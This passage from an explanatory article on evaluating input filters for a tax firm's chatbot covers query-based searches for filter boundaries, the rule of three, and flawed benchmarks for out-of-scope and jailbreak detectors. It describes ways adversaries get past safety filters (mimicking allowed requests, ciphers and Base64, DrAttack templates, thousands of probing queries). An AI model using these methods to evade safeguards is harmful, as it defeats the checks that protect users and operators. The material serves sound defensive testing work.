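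Their theory covers filters whose accepted or rejected region is convex (free of dents and holes). Balls and ellipsoids are convex, so the theory covers many filters that accept a closed region around allowed data. It doesn't cover a nearest-neighbour filter whose accepted region consists of separate balls.

For a convex accepted region, the number of queries an adversary needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, D, and with L, the number of halving steps needed to narrow down the cost. A randomised method achieves this for any convex measure of cost. L is usually small. If the adversary's existing accepted input costs 1,000 times the known lower limit, seven steps are enough to get within 10% of the best cost. By comparison, trying every combination of ten values for each of 100 features would take 10¹⁰⁰ queries.

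The adversary needs only one accepted input close to the intended attack. It can leave most of the boundary unmapped, which avoids the exponentially many queries that mapping a general convex region can take. Keeping the filter's design secret therefore gives less protection than the size of the search space suggests.

A convex rejected region corresponds to a simple denylist. If cost is the weighted sum of the changes to each feature, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to L + √L × D. If cost is straight-line distance, the search can require exponentially many queries. So in this model a convex allowlist is no harder to search than a convex denylist, and for some costs it is much easier. This is because finding the nearest point inside a convex region is a standard optimisation problem, while finding the nearest point outside one can require checking a huge number of directions.

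These results describe a worst case. Nelson and colleagues assume that the adversary knows which features the filter uses, can submit any combination of feature values, and faces a filter that doesn't change. A customer of the tax firm can submit only text, and many points in the embedding space correspond to no text. The accepted input closest to a request for a poem may also be useless to the adversary, because it may not produce a poem.

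However, searches do work on real systems. Sehwag and his co-authors tested Clarifai's commercial image-moderation service, which returned a confidence score for each category. They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothes and noise. With about 3,000 queries on average, they got the service to give every image whichever label they chose from suggestive, explicit, gory or drug-related. The goal was to cause false alarms, which could overwhelm human moderators with harmless images.

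The firm can make the search harder by returning a plain refusal instead of a score, so that each query reveals less. It can also limit the number of blocked requests per account. With a limit of 50 a day, a search that needs 3,000 blocked queries would take 60 days from one account, but only one day from 60 accounts. Nelson and his co-authors note that queries centred on the adversary's ideal input make the adversary's intention easier to infer, so the firm could look for long runs of similar blocked requests. Changing the filter regularly also disrupts a search, but a firm that retrains it on live traffic has to guard against poisoning.

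### What each kind of filter leaves to find

A denylist admits requests by default, so an adversary can ask openly for anything that isn't listed. For a forbidden request, the adversary can try unusual wordings, other languages or codes, because unusual requests tend to get past the filter.

An allowlist with a truly closed region reverses this. It refuses strange wording, so the adversary has to make the request resemble an allowed one. The query results show that the boundary may be easy to find, but this still restricts the adversary, because mimicry works only if the disguised request still gets the wanted answer.

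Many learned allowlists don't enclose the region they accept. An adversary may get past a two-class filter trained on tax questions and borrowed negatives with either a disguised request or a string of symbols that resembles neither class. A distance limit around the allowed examples would block many inputs of the second kind, but it would also cause more refusals for customers who write in unusual ways.

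An adversary can do more with mimicry when the allowed class is broader. Nobody can request a poem through a field that accepts only a reference number. But if a chatbot accepts any question about tax, an adversary can make any request that can be phrased as one, such as asking for an explanation of the home-office deduction in rhyming couplets.

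## Measuring error on a class that cannot be sampled

The tax firm can collect off-topic requests, run its filter on them and count how many the filter admits. This gives an error rate for the source of those requests. Off-topic requests don't all come from one source, so the firm also has to judge how far that rate applies outside its own test.

### What a test with no errors establishes

Suppose the filter admits none of 3,000 off-topic requests. Its true false-accept rate could still be above zero. If the rate is F, the chance of seeing no false accepts in n independent tests is (1 − F)ⁿ. For n = 3,000, this chance drops to 5% when F is about 0.1%, so the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, which gives a general rule for a test with no errors:

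upper limit on F ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications, if the series has more than 30 patients. The firm would need 30,000 tests without an error to bring the limit down to 0.01%.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent draws. If the firm made its 3,000 requests by putting 100 subjects into each of 30 templates, and the filter reacts mainly to the template, the test is equivalent to only about 30 draws and the limit is nearer 10%. The rule also fails if the firm corrects the filter's mistakes on these requests and then counts its errors on them again, because the filter has been fitted to the test.

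The 0.1% limit applies only to the distribution that the test sampled. Suppose 5% of real off-topic requests are of kinds that the test left out. The filter might admit all of them, so the limit on its overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%. Expanding the test to 3 million requests from the same source would lower the limit only to 5.0%.

The filter's error rate on one kind of request in the test can also be higher than the overall limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age. If the firm's 3,000 requests include 100 of each of 30 kinds, the limit for any one kind is 3%.

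### One million messages

The effect of an error rate depends on how common off-topic messages are. Suppose 2% of one million messages are off-topic, and the filter blocks 1% of the on-topic messages and admits 5% of the off-topic ones.

| | Admitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 980,000 allowed messages | 970,200 | 9,800 |
| 20,000 off-topic messages | 1,000 | 19,000 |

The filter wrongly blocks almost ten times as many messages as it wrongly admits, although its false-reject rate is lower than its false-accept rate. About a third of the messages it blocks are legitimate, and that share would rise to 91% if only 0.1% of messages were off-topic. A test with 500 messages of each class would produce 5 false rejects and 25 false accepts, making false accepts look like the more common error.

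The filter's overall accuracy is 98.9%, but admitting every question would score 98%. The filter prevents 19,000 off-topic answers but refuses 9,800 legitimate questions, so it is worth using only if an off-topic answer costs the firm more than about half as much as a wrongful refusal.

### Tuning and testing on the same outliers

Many published error rates are too low because researchers tuned the detector on the same outliers they used to test it. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) measured this effect with a third dataset. They trained an ordinary two-class classifier to separate allowed images from one set of outliers, then tested it on allowed images and a different set of outliers. The classifier was nearly perfect on the two datasets it had trained on, but its average accuracy was only 68% with the new outliers.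 Guessing would score 50%, because the two classes had equal weight.

The two-dataset test tended to overstate accuracy more for methods that could adapt more freely to the first set of outliers. A builder who relied on that test would probably have picked the plain classifier. The more constrained methods were not reliable either. ODIN, the best of them on larger images, averaged below 80% accuracy.

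Shafaei and colleagues ran 308 such experiments for each method, covering every compatible combination of three datasets, so that no single choice of outliers determined the result. The tax firm could copy this design by setting its threshold with cooking questions, testing with hockey questions, and then repeating this with other pairs of subjects.

### Allowed items among the test negatives

A flawed test can also make a filter look worse than it is. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, examined 400 random images from each of a group of popular test outlier sets for ImageNet. These sets should contain none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

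| Test set | Images containing an allowed object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy | 53.4% |
| SSB, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |

Some of the overlap is in the labels. Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. In other images, the allowed object is in the background, such as a pole beside an empty desert road. A strong classifier recognised the pole and admitted the image, which counted as a false accept, while a weaker classifier missed the pole, rejected the image and was scored as correct. On Species, more than 85% of the images counted as false accepts for one strong detector contained an allowed object.

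The two SSB sets are the ImageNet tests that Vaze and colleagues built. Both contain some allowed objects, so the AUROCs the team reported on them for its improved classifier are probably too low. This overlap doesn't explain why the classifier did worse on the hard set, since the easy set contains more allowed objects.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They did not choose the classes at random, because nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that might appear when a system is in use. Even this clean set therefore measures error only on its own 64 classes.

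### Differences in style and source

Negatives often differ from allowed inputs in style as well as content. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) notes that the two kinds of shift can happen together. A high score then doesn't show which difference the filter used. This was the case in T3's evaluation, where the safe and harmful prompts came from different datasets.

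*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts. The data came from 18 datasets, most of which contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset was often enough to know the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the detector's AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. With three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Part of the drop may come from pooling scores across classifiers, since each held-out dataset had its own classifier, but accuracy on individual datasets fell too, in one case from 94.5% to 69.1%. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap. Its cause is uncertain, because removing 14 dataset-specific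 features barely changed the result.

Topic-matched pairs remove some of these unwanted cues. JailbreakBench, for example, has 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The tax firm could pair "How do I declare the rent from my flat?" with "How do I advertise the rent for my flat?" A filter that reacts only to the mention of rent, or to the way customers write, will classify both questions the same way and get one wrong.

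Even matched pairs can differ in length. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the JailbreakBench pairs to study whether two safety filters internally represent harmful content when it is written in any of 19 encodings, such as a cipher. An ordinary significance test found a signal for 17 encodings in one filter and 12 in the other, but only 6 and 7 remained after allowing for differences in length. They also put harmless prompts through every encoding, because a filter that blocks anything encoded would otherwise get a perfect score.

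### Near and far requests

CLINC150, an early benchmark for out-of-scope requests, reduces differences in style between the two classes by having crowd workers write both. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected 22,500 short requests for 150 tasks that an assistant supports, such as moving money between accounts, and 1,200 requests that it doesn't support, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote in response to out-of-scope prompts were out of scope, so the team had to check them against all 150 tasks.

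BERT, then a new language model, assigned about 97% of the supported requests to the right task. It identified only 40% of the out-of-scope requests after training on 100 examples of them, and 59% after training on 250. The best system in the comparison identified 66%. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026).

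For an assistant with a narrow job, however, most of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are easy to reject. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of them and found that four related to banking and none to credit cards. To get out-of-scope requests that were closer to the allowed ones, they chose five of the 15 banking tasks that resembled the other ten and treated requests for those five as out of scope. For example, asking when a bill is due became out of scope, but asking for the amount of the bill was still allowed.

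With five training examples per task, the language model RoBERTa caught 97.0% of the far requests and 78.4% of the near ones. It handled 83.8% of the allowed requests correctly in both tests. Hiding the words that the confused tasks had in common didn't fix most of the mistakes, so shared vocabulary was not the only cause.

A single catch rate for this model would depend on the mix of requests in the test. It would be 95% if nine out of ten requests were far from the allowed topic, like hockey, but 80% if nine out of ten were near it, like bookkeeping. The tax firm should therefore report a separate rate for each kind.

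### Holding out whole kinds

A builder can estimate how a filter handles unfamiliar negatives by leaving one kind out of training and then testing the filter on it. Using this method, Yunis and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model rejected 95% of the sampled kinds of task but only 28% of the others.

The same design gave much better results in a study of jailbreaks. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, holding out five types of jailbreak in turn. When the training data included every type, the classifier missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. On the held-out types, it missed 0% to 8%.

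Those low rates partly reflect how similar the types were. Three of the five belong to one group, in which the prompt claims special privileges for the model, so the training data included types similar to each of them. The highest miss rate was for ethical appeals, which give the model a moral reason to break its rules and which Hawkins and colleagues describe as the most distinct type. They also used classifiers to assign many of the type labels and report only that the classifiers' accuracy was above 80%, so some examples of a "held-out" type may have remained in the training data.

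A held-out kind can be trivial to detect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from four held-out families, with no false alarms. All four families have the same goal of extracting a chatbot's hidden instructions. Results can also differ greatly between families. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one safety filter let through 3% of attempts from one attack family and 19% from another.

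Choosing what to hold out is therefore another choice of negatives. If the tax firm trains its filter on cooking questions and holds out baking questions, the filter will probably do well, but the firm will learn little from the result. Holding out bookkeeping questions would be a more useful test.

### A threshold found afterwards

A filter may give an unseen kind of attack higher scores than harmless prompts and still miss every example if its threshold is too high. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on text embeddings to give each prompt a harm score between 0 and 1. They used validation data to set a default threshold of 0.25, then tested the classifier on three families of attack.

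The filter caught all 60 prompts with gibberish suffixes and all 100 in Base64, which it decodes first. It caught none of the 60 from DrAttack, a method that breaks up a harmful request and places the pieces in a harmless-looking template. Lowering the threshold changed this abruptly:

| Threshold | DrAttack prompts caught |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.07 | 0% |
| 0.06 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 58% |
| 0.04 | 75% |
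| 0.03 | 100% |

Ahmed and colleagues found the 0.03 threshold by trying different thresholds on the DrAttack prompts themselves. The other attacks could not have led them to it, because prompts from those attacks averaged 0.79 and 0.63, and any threshold from 0.03 to 0.25 would have caught practically all of them. Even with the lower threshold, the miss rate on similar DrAttack prompts could be as high as 5% by the rule of three, and prompts from the next attack family might score 0.01.

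The paper suggests using a threshold of 0.03 only for prompts that contain typical DrAttack phrases, such as "As a researcher", but this also requires knowing the attack family. Using 0.03 for every prompt would be simpler, but the paper's figures conflict on how many harmless prompts that would block. It reports that none of 2,000 harmless prompts scored above 0.027, yet the classifier's precision and recall at the default threshold imply that 5% or 6% of harmless prompts scored above 0.25.

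A builder can set a threshold in advance using only the allowed class. The tax firm could decide to accept refusing 1% of legitimate questions, then choose the strictest threshold within that limit. This controls the false-reject rate on questions like those in the sample. The filter's catch rate on an unknown family still depends on where that family's scores fall, and tax questions contain no information about that.

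Researchers often tune a separate threshold for each benchmark, which obscures this problem in published scores. In *GuardNet* (2026), trying different thresholds raised the filter's F-measure from 0.77 to 0.92, and the paper warns that tuning on the final test set makes results too optimistic. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's evaluation, instead applies one threshold, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, to all 16 of its benchmarks.

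### What a builder can honestly report

The best source of test requests is the firm's own traffic, because it contains the off-topic requests that people actually send. In the example with one million messages, the firm could read 3,000 random messages that the filter admitted and 3,000 that it blocked. It would expect about three off-topic messages among those admitted and 1,980 among those blocked. Scaling up both counts gives an estimate of the false-accept rate without assuming how common off-topic requests are. But with only three errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

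Privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading the messages. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied this situation with three safety filters, which missed an average of 46% to 59% of unsafe inputs across 13 public datasets. They used labelled data from other datasets to train or prompt other models to predict whether each filter decision was right. For the weakest filter, the best predictor was right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for assuming the filter was always right. Its accuracy varied sharply between datasets, so it is better suited to finding suspicious decisions than to estimating an error rate.

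An honest report from the tax firm might contain the following results, with numbers invented for this example. The firm fixed the threshold before running the tests.

| What the firm tested | Errors | Upper limit on error rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random tax questions from June | 30 of 3,000 blocked | 1.4% |
| New examples of off-topic kinds used in training | 0 of 3,000 admitted | 0.1% |
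| Bookkeeping questions, held out of training | 24 of 200 admitted | 16% |
| Random messages that the filter admitted in June | 3 of 3,000 off-topic | 0.26% |
| Kinds of request that nobody tested | No data | 100% |

The fourth row gives the share of admitted messages that were off-topic, which is different from the share of off-topic messages that the filter admitted. Both June samples describe only that month's customers, so the firm would have to repeat the sampling as its traffic changes. It should also publish the test requests or describe how it collected them, so readers can judge which other requests the test set resembles.

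None of these limits applies to an adversary, who can keep changing a request until it gets through. The firm can instead report how many people tried to get past the filter, how long they spent, what they knew about it and which methods worked. Even if 3,000 attempts all fail, the rule of three gives no limit on the next adversary's chance of success, because that adversary may try something the testers didn't think of.
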